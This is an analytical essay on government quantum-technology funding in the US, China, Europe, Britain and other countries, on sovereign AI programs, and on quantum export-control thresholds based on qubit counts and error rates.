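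Official interest rose. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found that official documents mentioning quantum technology surged after the session. China's five-year plan for 2016–2020 mentioned quantum communication once, while the plan for 2021–2025 mentioned quantum technology seven times.

However, Chinese scientists had been pursuing the same goal as Google for years before its announcement. Pan had already told a provincial newspaper that he planned to reach quantum supremacy by 2020, or possibly a year or two earlier, according to the South China Morning Post's *China building world's biggest quantum research facility*. Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had opened a quantum computing laboratory in 2015. ChinaFile's *Quantum Computing and Alibaba's Leap of Faith* reported that Alibaba promised it 30 million yuan a year for five years. Chinese research was also moving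 toward computing, with papers on quantum computing increasing by 14.1% a year between 2011 and 2019 and those on quantum communication by 8.9%.

The budget that people associated with the Politburo session also predated it. Chen, citing state media, wrote that month that investment in the national program would reach 100 billion yuan by 2022. But the Anhui Business Daily, a provincial government newspaper, had earlier reported a plan for about $2.95 billion a year from 2017 to 2022, which comes to nearly the same amount over five years. American analysts were citing that plan by September 2018, a year before Google's result.

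Google's influence is easier to see in the experiments that Chinese scientists published. In December 2020 a team in Hefei announced quantum supremacy using particles of light. In June 2021 Chinese researchers described a 66-qubit superconducting processor, the same general type as Google's, and claimed a "strong" advantage over ordinary computers. Matching a rival's demonstration costs much less than matching its budget. Xi's concern about supply chains may have had another cause, since the United States began cutting Huawei off from American technology in 2019.

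In each of these cases, a program was already under way when the rival's success or misconduct became news. The news helped advocates and got leaders' attention, but the published budgets show no jump that only the news could explain. The American figures are good enough to make this fairly convincing, but the Chinese figures are so poor that a jump could go unnoticed.

### How a plan for one laboratory became China's budget

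The most quoted figure for Chinese spending is $15.3 billion. A European defense official cited it in 2023 to Marin Ivezic, a consultant on quantum security, but couldn't say where it came from. Ivezic (2026) complains in *The $15.3 Billion Number That Everyone Cites and Nobody Can Verify* that McKinsey, the consulting firm that made the figure famous, never explained how it was derived. This criticism is too harsh, because most of the figure's origin can be traced through public sources.

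The $15.3 billion figure for China's quantum spending began with a plan, reported in the Anhui Business Daily, for the national quantum laboratory in Hefei. In April 2021, CIFAR listed 100 billion yuan over five years as government funding to build and run that laboratory, and converted the sum to $15.3 billion at the January 2021 exchange rate. In 2022, McKinsey gave $15.3 billion as the amount China had committed to quantum computing. A chart of McKinsey's figures for 2023, reproduced in quantum-industries.eu's *Investments in quantum technology*, lists CIFAR's report and a press search as its sources.

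The claim grew stronger as it was repeated. A plan for one laboratory came to be described as a national commitment, and by June 2024 The Next Web (2024) reported that China "is spending" the money. In June 2026 SCSP (2026), the policy institute behind the Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy, put estimated Chinese government spending at roughly $15 billion "by late 2024". Yet the OECD had said in 2025, in a line Ivezic quotes, that actual expenditures "have not been reported".

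There are good reasons to doubt that China spent so much. RAND's China specialists told Parker and colleagues that the Chinese government often announces ambitious spending goals and then misses them. In May 2019, two years into the supposed five-year plan, the Hefei laboratory was nearly built but still needed final approval from the central government, according to *Hefei eyes sustainable growth with rapid high-tech strides* (Zhu, 2019).

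Lu Chao-Yang, a leading physicist at the laboratory, told New Scientist in 2021 that "we're still waiting for the real money", partly because some Chinese scientists were unconvinced. Two years later he told Foreign Policy that he had no idea how the $15 billion rumor started and that the real amount was "maybe 25 percent of that".

Lu's estimate is the best available from an insider, but it could be too low. He may not know what provinces, state companies and the armed forces spend. He also wanted more Chinese funding, so he had a reason to understate it. In the same 2021 interview, he guessed that Google alone might invest more than all of China and warned that further delay would leave China behind. American advocates likewise point to Chinese spending and warn that the United States will fall behind.

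Parker and colleagues believe the $10 billion figure for the Hefei laboratory came from a common mistake in translating Chinese numbers. They did not find the figure in Chinese-language media, which had reported 7 billion yuan ($1.06 billion) in 2017. Chinese has a single word, *yi*, for 100 million, so 7 billion is 70 *yi*. A translator who took *yi* to mean a billion would write 70 billion yuan, which was a little over $10 billion at the time.

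RAND doesn't spell out these steps, but they fit the evidence. MERICS could confirm only 7 billion yuan for the laboratory's initial construction. The South China Morning Post gave the budget as 76 billion yuan, which may be the same mistake applied to 76 *yi* (7.6 billion). Ivezic mentions that the $10 billion may instead have covered Micius, the Beijing–Shanghai line and other projects as well as the laboratory. Under either explanation, the laboratory alone cost less than $10 billion.

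These doubts greatly change the comparison with the United States. McKinsey compared China's $15.3 billion with $1.9 billion for the US government, a ratio of 8 to 1. A quarter of the Chinese figure, about $3.8 billion, would make the ratio 2 to 1. Later comparisons updated the American figure but left the Chinese one almost unchanged.

| Source | China | United States | Ratio | Ratio using a quarter of the Chinese figure |
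|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey in 2022, quoted by The Wire China | $15.3 billion | $1.9 billion | 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| The Next Web, 2024 | $15.3 billion | $3.8 billion | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| SCSP, 2026 | about $15 billion | about $6 billion | 2.5 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

Private investment narrows the gap further. By mid-2021, Parker and colleagues had found $1.28 billion in announced venture capital for American quantum start-ups and $44 million in capital for Chinese ones. Suppose McKinsey's figure for Chinese government funding is cut to a quarter. Adding the private capital to the government figures then gives about $3.9 billion for China and $3.2 billion for the United States, or 1.2 to 1. Without the cut, China would lead by nearly 5 to 1.

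This sum is only a rough check, because the private totals cover money that start-ups had already raised by 2021, while the government totals include money promised for later years. The private totals also leave out what companies such as Google and IBM spend on their own research. McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor 2026* (2026) still warns that data on Chinese start-ups are limited. And much "private" money in China comes from the state. In 2022 Origin Quantum raised $148 million, mostly from state-owned funds. That was more than three times RAND's total for all Chinese start-ups.

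Annual figures disagree even more. Parker and colleagues put US government spending at $450–710 million a year. The United States would be spending five to eight times as much as China based on the $84 million in Pan's article, but China would be spending four to seven times as much as the United States based on the plan in the Anhui Business Daily. Exchange rates also complicate the comparison, because a dollar's worth of yuan buys more in China than a dollar does in America. Parker and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which government spent more, and nothing published since has settled the question.

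### What the two governments did

The main US quantum law, the National Quantum Initiative Act, expired in the fall of 2023, according to Nextgov's *Senate committee approves quantum reauthorization bill with 7 amendments* (2026). A government that believed its rival was outspending it by 8 to 1 might be expected to renew such a law on time. Parts of the Act survive, since the president's 2026 order on quantum technology still relies on it for an advisory committee, but agencies lost the multiyear spending plan Congress had approved.

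Lawmakers introduced a renewal in January 2026. Senator Todd Young's office announced the Senate Commerce Committee's approval on April 14 in *Led by Young and Cantwell, National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act Unanimously Passes* (2026). Young, the bill's sponsor, said the country needed the talent and research to "outcompete China", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Senate Commerce Committee advances Young's bipartisan quantum tech bill*.

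The House science committee soon passed its own version. Quantum Computing Report's *House Committee Passes Their Version of the U.S. National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization* noted that both chambers still had to vote and reconcile their bills. Congress had not renewed the Act by June 2026, and there has been no public sign of a floor vote since.

Congress evidently kept funding quantum research through its ordinary budgets despite the delay. SCSP's estimate of about $6 billion over seven years works out to roughly $860 million a year, well above the 2021 level. The delay did leave researchers less sure of funding in later years, and SCSP lists annual budgets and expiring laws among the weaknesses of the American approach. Nearly everyone in Congress seems to support quantum research, but few have treated it as urgent.

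The president moved faster. On June 22, 2026, he signed Executive Order 14413, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. It opens by crediting him with signing the 2018 Act and doubling federal investment in the field, and warns that "other nations move quickly to challenge American leadership". It never names China. The order covers several kinds of work:

- **Computing.** The government will seek to deliver at least one quantum computer for scientific discovery to an Energy Department site. The department had 90 days to identify the technical specifications and 180 days to explore costs and partnerships with companies.
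- **Sensing.** The Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, must choose at least three new quantum sensors and put them into use by September 30, 2028.
- **Industry and workers.** Agencies will plan for American-made components, more access to factories, special pay for government specialists and new training institutes. They may offer prizes or promise in advance to buy products that meet a set standard.
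- **Security and allies.** The FBI will propose a larger team to protect quantum research from spies, and diplomats will coordinate market access, investment limits and export controls with friendly countries.

The order also calls for a national center to measure how well quantum computers perform. This could reduce the influence of hype by giving officials their own evidence about companies' claims. A revised national strategy is due by December 19, 2026.

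The order sets no funding amount and applies only as far as Congress provides funds, a standard condition in executive orders because a president can't appropriate money. The strongest recent American statement about quantum leadership therefore did not by itself increase spending. In July, two senators introduced a bill to put parts of the order into law and direct the Department of War to support quantum technology, according to *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Bolster National Security and Innovation through Quantum Technologies* (2026), a post on the state politics blog South Dakota War College.

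The government has also signed letters of intent with nine quantum companies, covering more than $2 billion. This is more than the 2018 Act authorized in total, though letters of intent don't guarantee payment. The money would go to companies, whereas the Act mainly supported research at laboratories and universities. If the government receives shares in return, it will have a financial interest in the companies' success, and officials may find it harder to judge their claims impartially.

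Chinese leaders' statements have been more consistent. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026–2030, include quantum technology among the future industries that should drive growth. China's spending is harder to track. In March 2025 officials announced a National Venture Guidance Fund, which uses government bonds to attract local and private investors. According to CSIS's *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement*, the fund will approach 1 trillion yuan, or $138 billion, and quantum technology is one of its priorities.

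This fund could easily produce another misleading number. In December 2025 it gained three regional funds worth about 122 billion yuan ($17.5 billion), which many reports described as quantum investment. Ivezic points out that the regional funds also cover AI, semiconductors, hydrogen energy and other fields, and that nobody has disclosed quantum technology's share. A reader who added the whole $17.5 billion to the old $15.3 billion could wrongly conclude that Chinese spending had doubled.

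State companies have made more specific commitments. China Telecom put 3 billion yuan into a quantum technology group in Hefei and took control of QuantumCTek, a leading maker of quantum communication equipment.

Meanwhile, China's largest private technology companies have pulled back from quantum research, so not every Chinese laboratory is racing to expand. Alibaba closed its quantum laboratory in November 2023 and gave the equipment to Zhejiang University. In January 2024, Baidu gave its laboratory to a research academy backed by the Beijing city government. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (2024), from a Washington think tank, interprets the closures as part of a state effort to tighten control over quantum research. That is plausible because the equipment went to public institutions. But companies also drop research that is expensive and far from making money, and the closures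 alone can't show who made the decision.

Chinese advocates also have an exaggerated picture of the United States. A 2024 report by a Chinese government research institute and a quantum think tank said that China's biggest problem was the lack of a national framework like the American Act of 2018. The report called for one to help China overcome America's "technological blockade". By then the Act had expired, and its supporters in Washington were asking for it to be renewed to keep up with China.

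The budget record gives the race reading only limited support. Each government watches the other, and both have kept funding quantum research, but neither has acted as though it expected to lose everything within a few years. The hype reading explains the arguments for funding better than the amounts spent. A weak figure lasted for years in those arguments because it was useful, but U.S. spending grew fairly steadily whether the available information was good or bad.

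### The same arguments in AI

American leaders have used similar language to justify public work on AI. In November 2025 the president launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up science with AI, and declared that the United States was in a race for global dominance of the technology. The work depended on money from Congress, as did the quantum order seven months later. Officials could make this case by pointing to a strong rival, without estimating how much China spent on AI.

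Chinese officials announced the country's venture guidance fund less than two months after American companies presented Stargate, a huge data-center project, at the White House. AI is one of the fund's fields, but the timing is weak evidence that it was a response to Stargate, because a bond-backed fund of this size, covering everything from chips to hydrogen, probably took much longer than two months to prepare.

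Some public money for AI goes to testing, which could make exaggerated claims harder to sustain. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to fund the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and make it permanent by law. The center can download leading Chinese models and compare them directly with American ones, as it did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. A rival's progress in AI is therefore much easier to check than its spending. Outsiders can test a quantum computer only if its owner gives them access. When the newsletter writer Brian Siegelwax tried Origin Quantum's online machine, he found higher error rates than on other systems and only one user waiting in line.

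## Do other states race or seek independence?

Governments worldwide have announced about $55.7 billion for quantum technology since 2013, according to the OECD. Most of these governments have no chance of leading in every branch. *Quantum Diplomacy within the Southeast Asia Quantum Ecosystem* (Choong, Shah and Yap, 2025) observes that most Southeast Asian countries can't afford to develop quantum computing, communication and sensing at the same time. It suggests that neighbors build on their separate strengths and share the results.

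If such governments want independence, they should be willing to use a trusted ally's better machine instead of insisting on their own. Nearly every national strategy promises some kind of leadership, so these governments' purchases and choice of suppliers are better evidence of their aims than their strategy documents.

### What ten governments have promised

The sums below are announced amounts. PostQuantum's *Quantum Geopolitics* gives the German and French figures, and Physics World's *The UK's national quantum strategy* gives the Dutch one. Most of the others come from the governments themselves.

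| Government | Announced sum | Period | Stated aim | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and member states | More than €11 billion | Five years to mid-2025 | Global leadership by 2030 | Quantum Act proposed in November 2026 |
| Britain | £2.5 billion | Ten years, under the 2023 strategy | A "world leading quantum-enabled economy" | Up to £2 billion announced in March 2026, half of it old money |
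| Germany | €3 billion | 2023–2026 | A universal quantum computer by 2026 | 2025 target of two error-corrected computers by 2030 |
| France | €1.8 billion | 2021–2025 | A place among the top players | €500 million program for French computer makers, 2024 |
| Netherlands | $740 million (€615 million) | Seven years | A leading international center | Government canceled further rounds of the fund that pays for it, 2024 |
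| Japan | ¥1.05 trillion (about $7 billion), shared with advanced chips | From late 2024 | 10 million users of quantum technology by 2030 | American and Japanese machines entered service in 2025 |
| South Korea | At least 3 trillion won (about $2.3 billion), including private money | 2023–2035 | 85% of the leading country's level | Law to promote quantum technology took effect in 2024 |
| India | ₹60 billion (about $730 million) | 2023–2031 | Computers with 50 to 1,000 qubits | Four national research hubs, 2024 |
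| Canada | C$360 million | Seven years from 2021 | World leadership in quantum computing | Up to C$92 million for four Canadian companies, December 2025 |
| Australia | A$940 million for one company | From 2024 | An error-corrected computer in Brisbane | A$13 million for a domestic company, 2025 |

Adding these figures together would be misleading. The EU's €11 billion already includes the German, French and Dutch programs, and Design & Reuse's *Europe prepares its Quantum Act* (2025) puts the EU's own share at nearly €2 billion. France's €1.8 billion includes private and EU money as well as about €1 billion from the French state. Japan's figure also covers advanced chips, and nobody has published a clear breakdown, though news reports often treat all of it as quantum funding.

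Spending is much harder to find than promises. Design & Reuse describes the €11 billion as "committed", while Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026) describes the same total as "invested". Committed money may not have been spent yet. India's mission would need about ₹7.5 billion a year to spend its full budget on time, but the government set aside only ₹4.3 billion for 2024–25 and ₹6 billion for 2025–26.

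Rankings based on these figures are also uncertain. The European Parliament's *Quantum act* (2026), a briefing for its members, says that combined EU and national public investment is second only to China's. That ranking presumably relies on the $15.3 billion estimate for China. If the physicist Lu Chao-Yang was right that the true amount is about a quarter of that, Europe has been the world's largest public funder.

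South Korea's target is the most revealing in the table, and few other governments are so candid. The target is 85% of the leader's level, which a government that expected to win would be unlikely to choose. Korean officials were planning to follow closely enough to use, adapt and supply the technology, as the independence reading predicts.

### Britain sells a company and keeps the laboratory

Britain started its quantum program before any rival had a national program to copy or catch up with. The government announced £270 million over five years in 2013 and launched the program in 2014, before China's quantum satellite and the American quantum law. A later UK government strategy document calls the British program "the first of its kind in the world" and describes its purpose as supporting research and getting technologies out of the laboratory.

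The UK's 2023 National Quantum Strategy promised £2.5 billion over ten years. The UK National Quantum Technologies Programme's *UK Government publishes the National Quantum Strategy* (2023) adds that another £80 million would follow within two years. The strategy's aim of a "quantum-enabled economy" is as much about using quantum technology as inventing it, and a country can use machines it didn't design.

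The UK government had to decide how much domestic ownership mattered when IonQ, an American quantum computing company, agreed in June 2025 to buy Oxford Ionics. Oxford Ionics makes trapped-ion processors and held the world records for accuracy. Hogan Lovells (2025), the law firm that advised Oxford Ionics, put the price at $1.075 billion, all but about $10 million of it in IonQ shares. Ministers can block such a sale or attach conditions to it under the National Security and Investment Act of 2021.

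A lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *UK Set to Review Acquisition of Quantum Startup on National Security Grounds* (2025) said officials would worry that the startup's intellectual property might move to the United States and fall under American export controls, which could weaken Britain's ability to "own, operate and protect" the technology at home.

Ministers approved the sale on September 11, 2025. The UK government's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025) sets two conditions:

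1. The companies must host current and future generations of Oxford Ionics' hardware in Britain, so that the government can have it independently tested as part of its programs or contracts.
2. They must keep the science, engineering and infrastructure work in Britain, including qualified staff, manufacturing capacity and both physical and intangible assets.

The order allowed British ownership to end but was meant to keep nearly everything else in Britain. This fits the independence reading almost exactly. The intangible assets the order covers should include patents and know-how, but it binds only the two companies. If the US government restricted what IonQ could share with foreigners, including its own British staff, the conditions would not help much.

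Three months later, in December 2025, ministers imposed similar conditions when a US-owned company bought Oxford Nanoscience, which makes the refrigerators that cool many quantum computers (CMS, *Navigating UK investment screening rules amidst wave of investment in quantum technologies*). According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), the two orders required hardware, infrastructure and manufacturing capacity to stay in the UK, partly to ensure continuity of supply.

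The government's spending plans follow the same logic. In March 2026 Kendall (2026), then the science secretary, told Parliament that the government would invest up to £2 billion in quantum technology and have large machines running in Britain by the early 2030s. She called this commitment the first of its kind in the world, as ministers had called the 2014 program. Reuters' *UK's Reeves to pledge 1 billion pounds for quantum procurement* (2026) reported that the government had already announced £1 billion of the total.

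The other £1 billion is for buying computers through a program called ProQure. According to the UK government's *Contracts for Innovation*, companies could first win up to £14 million each to develop and test a prototype, and those that did well could then apply for up to £75 million. A separate purchase of large machines would come after 2030. The rules set no conditions on ownership, and foreign companies could lead a project, but they had to do most of the work in Britain, be completely free to develop and operate the technology there, and build a viable supply base.

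The first awards came on December 5, 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Britain's quantum pioneers backed to kickstart new era of reindustrialisation* (2026) announced more than £140 million for eleven "UK-based" companies, including Aegiq of Sheffield and Quantum Motion of London. That is about 7% of the £2 billion headline figure, and none of the £1 billion for large machines has been awarded. Quantinuum (2026), which is listed on Nasdaq in New York, announced a British quantum contract the same day. *Seven Companies Selected to Contribute to UK Quantum Testbed* names the American companies Infleqtion, QuEra and Rigetti among the winners of an earlier £30 million round.

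Some British founders think this openness is naive. Sebastian Weidt runs Universal Quantum, a Sussex company that builds trapped-ion computers. *Universal Quantum launches chip and calls for more UK quantum funding* (Ingham, 2026) reports his view that other countries show "strong, nationalistic thinking" while too much British contract money goes abroad. He has an obvious interest in the matter, and his own company complicates the argument because it has benefited from other countries' willingness to buy from foreigners. It is building a computer for the German Aerospace Center. An American investor also led its latest funding round, and it has promised to open a research center in Singapore.

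Weidt's argument about scale is stronger. IonQ paid almost 60 times as much for Oxford Ionics as the largest contract in ProQure's first stage was worth. Public contracts of this size can keep a laboratory busy, but they can't match what an American buyer would pay for the company.

British policy may also have a simpler motive than racing or independence, namely jobs and growth. Kendall's statement and the December announcement both devote more words to these than to foreign threats, and both cite an estimate that quantum computers could raise British productivity by 7% and create 100,000 jobs over about two decades. A government that mainly wanted good jobs in Sheffield would also insist on local work and care little about ownership, so the purchasing rules alone can't show whether the motive is jobs or independence. The takeover conditions are better evidence for independence, because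 ministers had to justify them on grounds of national security.

### Europe draws the line at ownership

The EU began by funding research through its Quantum Flagship, a ten-year, €1 billion program that has supported laboratories and companies across the continent since 2018. In December 2023 the member states declared that their "ultimate aim" was to make Europe the "quantum valley of the world". The European Commission's July 2025 strategy added plans for infrastructure, skills, companies, and space and dual-use technology.

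By then officials had concluded that research was not the main problem. According to Commission figures reported in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (Stanciuc, 2026), Europe has about a third of the world's quantum companies, and its governments have announced €8.6 billion in public funding, against €5.3 billion in the United States. The €8.6 billion evidently has a narrower scope than the €11 billion in the strategy. But EU start-ups raised €1.1 billion from private investors in 2025, while American start-ups raised about €7 billion.

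The Commission responded by proposing the Quantum Act on November 25, 2026. The European Parliament's *Quantum Act* tracker had listed it for the second quarter of the year, and *EU Quantum Act could arrive this year to support industry scale-up* (Tar, 2026) cites an official who said in September that it might slip into 2027. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the law will help turn research "into industrial capacity" and strengthen supply chains. The act would put national programs under a common strategy, run by the body that already manages Europe's public supercomputers.

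The most important part, according to Stanciuc, is a rule that public bodies could buy quantum technology only from companies under EU control or from partners the EU has approved through agreements with their home countries. Any company controlled by a government, company or citizen from outside the EU would fail the control test, including the European subsidiary of an American group. The rule would also cover subcontractors, and the Commission could require certain critical parts to come only from EU-controlled suppliers.

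Britain's conditions let Oxford Ionics keep working for the British government under an American owner. Under the EU rule, a start-up that sold itself to IonQ would lose its European public customers unless the United States became an approved partner. This would discourage takeovers, but it might also deter the foreign investors that European companies need, many of whom hope to sell to a larger company. Universal Quantum could not win another contract like its German one unless the EU approved Britain as a partner.

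The EU's choice of partners will show what the rule is for. If it quickly approves Britain, Canada, Japan and other friendly countries, it will have several suppliers and little to fear from any one of them. If it approves almost nobody, the rule will mainly protect European companies from competition, and public laboratories may have to use worse machines.

The Act is still a proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve and may change. It also provides no money, and Xinhua reports that funding will depend on the EU's next long-term budget. GeekRadar's *Europe's Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026) explains that the €50 billion in the headline of Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026) is the size the Commission hopes a new investment fund will reach, and that quantum companies would share the fund with other industries.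 People could easily repeat the figure as quantum funding anyway, as they have with China's $15.3 billion.

In 2021, the EU had tried to restrict research in a similar way. A draft plan for Horizon Europe, its main research program, would have kept British, Swiss and Israeli researchers out of major quantum and space projects. The Commission relied on a clause that lets it restrict participation to protect the EU's strategic assets, autonomy or security. All three countries had long taken part in EU research, and Britain's innovation agency had helped write the *Quantum Manifesto* that led to the Flagship.

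Universities and several member governments objected that Europe would be shutting out some of its best partners. The final rules that June were softer and let the EU admit partner countries that could give security assurances. Wider political disputes then led to much of the exclusion the draft had proposed. Switzerland lost its place in most of the program after it abandoned treaty talks with the EU, and Britain did not rejoin until 2024.

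The 2021 dispute makes a strict version of the Quantum Act less likely, because the governments that objected to the research ban will also vote on the purchasing rule. Physics World warns against treating the EU's 27 members as if they acted together. France tends to favor European suppliers more strongly than do countries whose laboratories work closely with British or American ones.

### When the better machine is foreign

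Australia made the most surprising choice. In April 2024 the federal government and the state of Queensland announced A$940 million in shares, grants and loans for PsiQuantum, a California company founded by physicists with British and Australian careers. In return, PsiQuantum would put its regional headquarters in Brisbane and build its first large, error-corrected computer there, with a target date of 2027.

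Australia had its own quantum computing companies, and the federal government held shares in one of them, Silicon Quantum Computing of Sydney. Opposition politicians and some local researchers complained that officials had settled on PsiQuantum before seriously considering anyone else. For comparison, a public investment fund put A$13 million into the domestic company Quantum Brilliance the following year.

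Australia was clearly not racing to build an all-Australian machine, but it is less clear whether the deal made it more independent. It will have the computer on its soil and a stake in the company, but the designs and most of the experts are in California and subject to American law. PsiQuantum also agreed a few months later to build a large machine in Chicago, so Australia cannot count on being the company's priority.

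It isn't clear that the foreign option was better. PsiQuantum had published impressive work on components but had never shown a complete computer of useful size. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later moved the company into the final phase of a program that tests whether such designs could work, which suggests that the Australian bet was reasonable. But when the two governments committed the money, they were relying on a forecast, and the hype reading explains that at least as well as the independence reading does.

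Other governments have avoided choosing between foreign and domestic quantum computers by buying both. Japan's national research institute, RIKEN, hosts machines from IBM and Quantinuum and one it developed with Fujitsu. Germany's Fraunhofer institutes began using an IBM computer near Stuttgart in 2021, under an arrangement that kept their data in Germany, while the government paid for German designs. This costs more than picking one supplier, but it means no single foreign company can cut off the country's access to quantum computers.

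France and Canada have been more protective of their own companies. The French program in the table, run by the armed forces ministry, pays only French companies. Canada's 2025 funding went to four domestic companies, three of which DARPA had already picked for evaluation. Canadian officials feared that American contracts would draw the companies to the United States. They were trying to keep them in Canada, a more modest goal than winning a race.

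Together, these purchases fit the independence reading better than the race reading. But no quantum computer yet does valuable work that an ordinary one can't, so a ministry gives up very little by picking a weaker domestic machine. Its preference for local suppliers won't be seriously tested until a foreign machine can do something it badly needs.

### Sovereign AI

That test has already come for AI. European policymakers tend to see AI as the technology they reacted to too late. The introduction to *Tech-Souveränität* (Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert comments on the Quantum Act, notes that quantum technology could become as important as AI is now and that "this time" the EU wants to be well placed early enough. In 2014, the year Britain's quantum program began, Google bought the London AI company DeepMind. Britain had no law at the time like the one it later used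 on IonQ.

"Sovereign AI" is the usual name for programs that give a country AI it can control. This can mean computers on home soil, models trained by domestic companies, or both. The British version closely resembles ProQure. Three days after the quantum awards, Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026) reported that the government would buy equipment from three domestic companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, for its national research computers. The sum is almost the same as in the quantum awards, and the state is again acting as an early customer for unproven companies.

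These purchases won't replace American chips soon. Isambard-AI, the public AI supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, runs on more than 5,000 chips from the American company Nvidia. The EU also depends on American chips, on a larger scale. Its 2025 plan called for up to five "gigafactories", computing centers with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help build them. No European company makes the advanced chips these centers would need.

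Having hardware in the country still provides some protection, which is why Britain wanted Oxford Ionics' hardware kept there. The United States could refuse to sell Britain new chips, but it would struggle to switch off those already running in Bristol. It could much more easily withdraw access to a model over the internet, and its 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models showed that this risk is real.

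South Korea has gone furthest in deciding which layers of AI to own. In 2025 its government picked five teams to build domestic models and asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. It has a similar target of 85% for quantum technology. In January 2026 officials dropped Naver, the country's biggest internet company, after finding that its model reused part of Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. But South Korea accepted American hardware, and was arranging to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips.

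Singapore's national AI program builds systems for Southeast Asian languages by adapting models that anyone can download. It earlier relied on American models, but in 2025 it based a new version on Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba can't take back a copy that Singapore has already downloaded. A country that wants its own quantum computer, by contrast, has to buy or build one. Downloading makes a modest kind of independence much cheaper in AI, though a downloaded model quickly becomes outdated and the next one depends on a foreign company being willing to publish it.

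Frontier AI costs far more than quantum technology. Ferrazzini (2025), in *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics*, notes that the quantum programs of the United States, China and the EU are still much smaller than their investments in AI. The companies behind Stargate, the American data-center project, announced plans to spend $500 billion over four years, about nine times what all the world's governments have announced for quantum technology since 2013. Even one European gigafactory, at an average of €4 billion from the fund, would cost as much as four Quantum Flagships.

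A middle-sized country can therefore support a respectable quantum computing company for the price of a few fighter jets, and perhaps a dozen countries do. Almost none of them could fund a frontier AI developer, let alone keep funding it as models improve. France comes closest with Mistral, whose private backers include the Dutch company ASML, but Mistral has raised a small fraction of what its American rivals spend.

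ASML may be the better example for Europe to follow. It is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so American and Chinese AI companies both depend on it. The Netherlands gained that position over decades by being very good at one difficult step in chipmaking, without ever having a leading AI model.

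## Do export controls hold a rival back?

Refusing to sell a technology hurts a buyer only while the buyer has no other supplier and can't make it itself. The Netherlands can do this with the machines that print advanced chips, because only the Dutch company ASML can make them. No country has a similar monopoly in quantum technology, so the United States needed other suppliers to refuse the same sales to China, but the organization that normally arranges this could not act.

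### A common list without Russia

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each state then controls under its own law. Every member has a veto. China is not a member, but Russia is, and Hogan Lovells reports that Russia has blocked updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Quantum computers were not yet on the lists.

Governments wrote the same controls into national law one at a time. Spain acted in 2023, and France, the Netherlands, Britain and Canada took similar steps. Germany had its own list by July 2024. DFN's *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), from Germany's research network, points out that several countries used identical wording, which suggests they had negotiated in secret beforehand. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, all but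 confirmed this when it published its own rule on September 6, 2024, and credited "extensive discussions with international partners".

The American rule requires a license to send the listed quantum items to any country, even Canada. Exporters can skip the application if the destination has adopted equivalent controls on the same item. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Takes New Approach for Export Controls on Quantum Computing* reports that only Britain and Italy qualified broadly at first, while Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Spain qualified for certain items. The exception gives other governments a reason to copy the list, because their companies then get American parts with less delay. When a country copies the list, it also closes off suppliers that a Chinese buyer could have tried after an American company refused.

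The European Union caught up in 2025, after at least seven member states had written their own lists, which could differ in language and coverage. The European Commission added items that Russia had blocked but EU governments supported, and the new list appeared on November 14, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The quantum computer entry in the EU (2025) list has the same numbers as the American one. Britain scheduled a parallel update for December 16 (Mondaq, 2025). The EU revised its list again in November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) summarizes changes mostly to chips, materials and aerospace, and mentions none for quantum computers.

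### Counting qubits and errors

The American text in the Federal Register (2024) sets a test based on a quantum computer's number of working physical qubits and the average error of its controlled-NOT gates. A controlled-NOT gate flips one qubit or leaves it alone, depending on the state of another. Two-qubit operations like this usually fail more often than single-qubit operations.

| Working physical qubits | Exporter needs a license if the average error is | Errors per operation at the limit |
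|---|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% or less | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100–199 | 0.1% or less | 1 in 1,000 |
| 200–349 | 0.2% or less | 1 in 500 |
| 350–499 | 0.3% or less | 1 in 333 |
| 500–699 | 0.4% or less | 1 in 250 |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% or less | 1 in 200 |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% or less | 1 in 167 |
| 2,000 or more | Anything | No limit |

The bureau combined qubit count and error rate because either can mislead on its own. A small machine with very accurate qubits may be easier to scale up than a large, inaccurate one. But a large machine can tolerate more errors and still correct them, so the limit on error rate rises with the number of qubits. The bureau estimates that this tolerance levels off at about 2,000 qubits and a 1% error rate.

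A machine with 105 working qubits belongs in the second row, so the exporter needs a license only if its average error is 0.1% or less. With an error of 0.05%, the machine would need a license. If six of its qubits stopped working, it would drop into the first row, where the limit is 0.01%, and the exporter would no longer need one.

Google's Willow and Zuchongzhi 3.0, from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, each have 105 qubits. Google reports an average two-qubit error of about 0.33% for the Willow chip it used in error correction, and USTC reports 0.38% for Zuchongzhi 3.0. Both rates are more than three times the maximum at which the export rule covers a chip of that size. The rule would cover a machine with either error rate only if it had at least 500 qubits.

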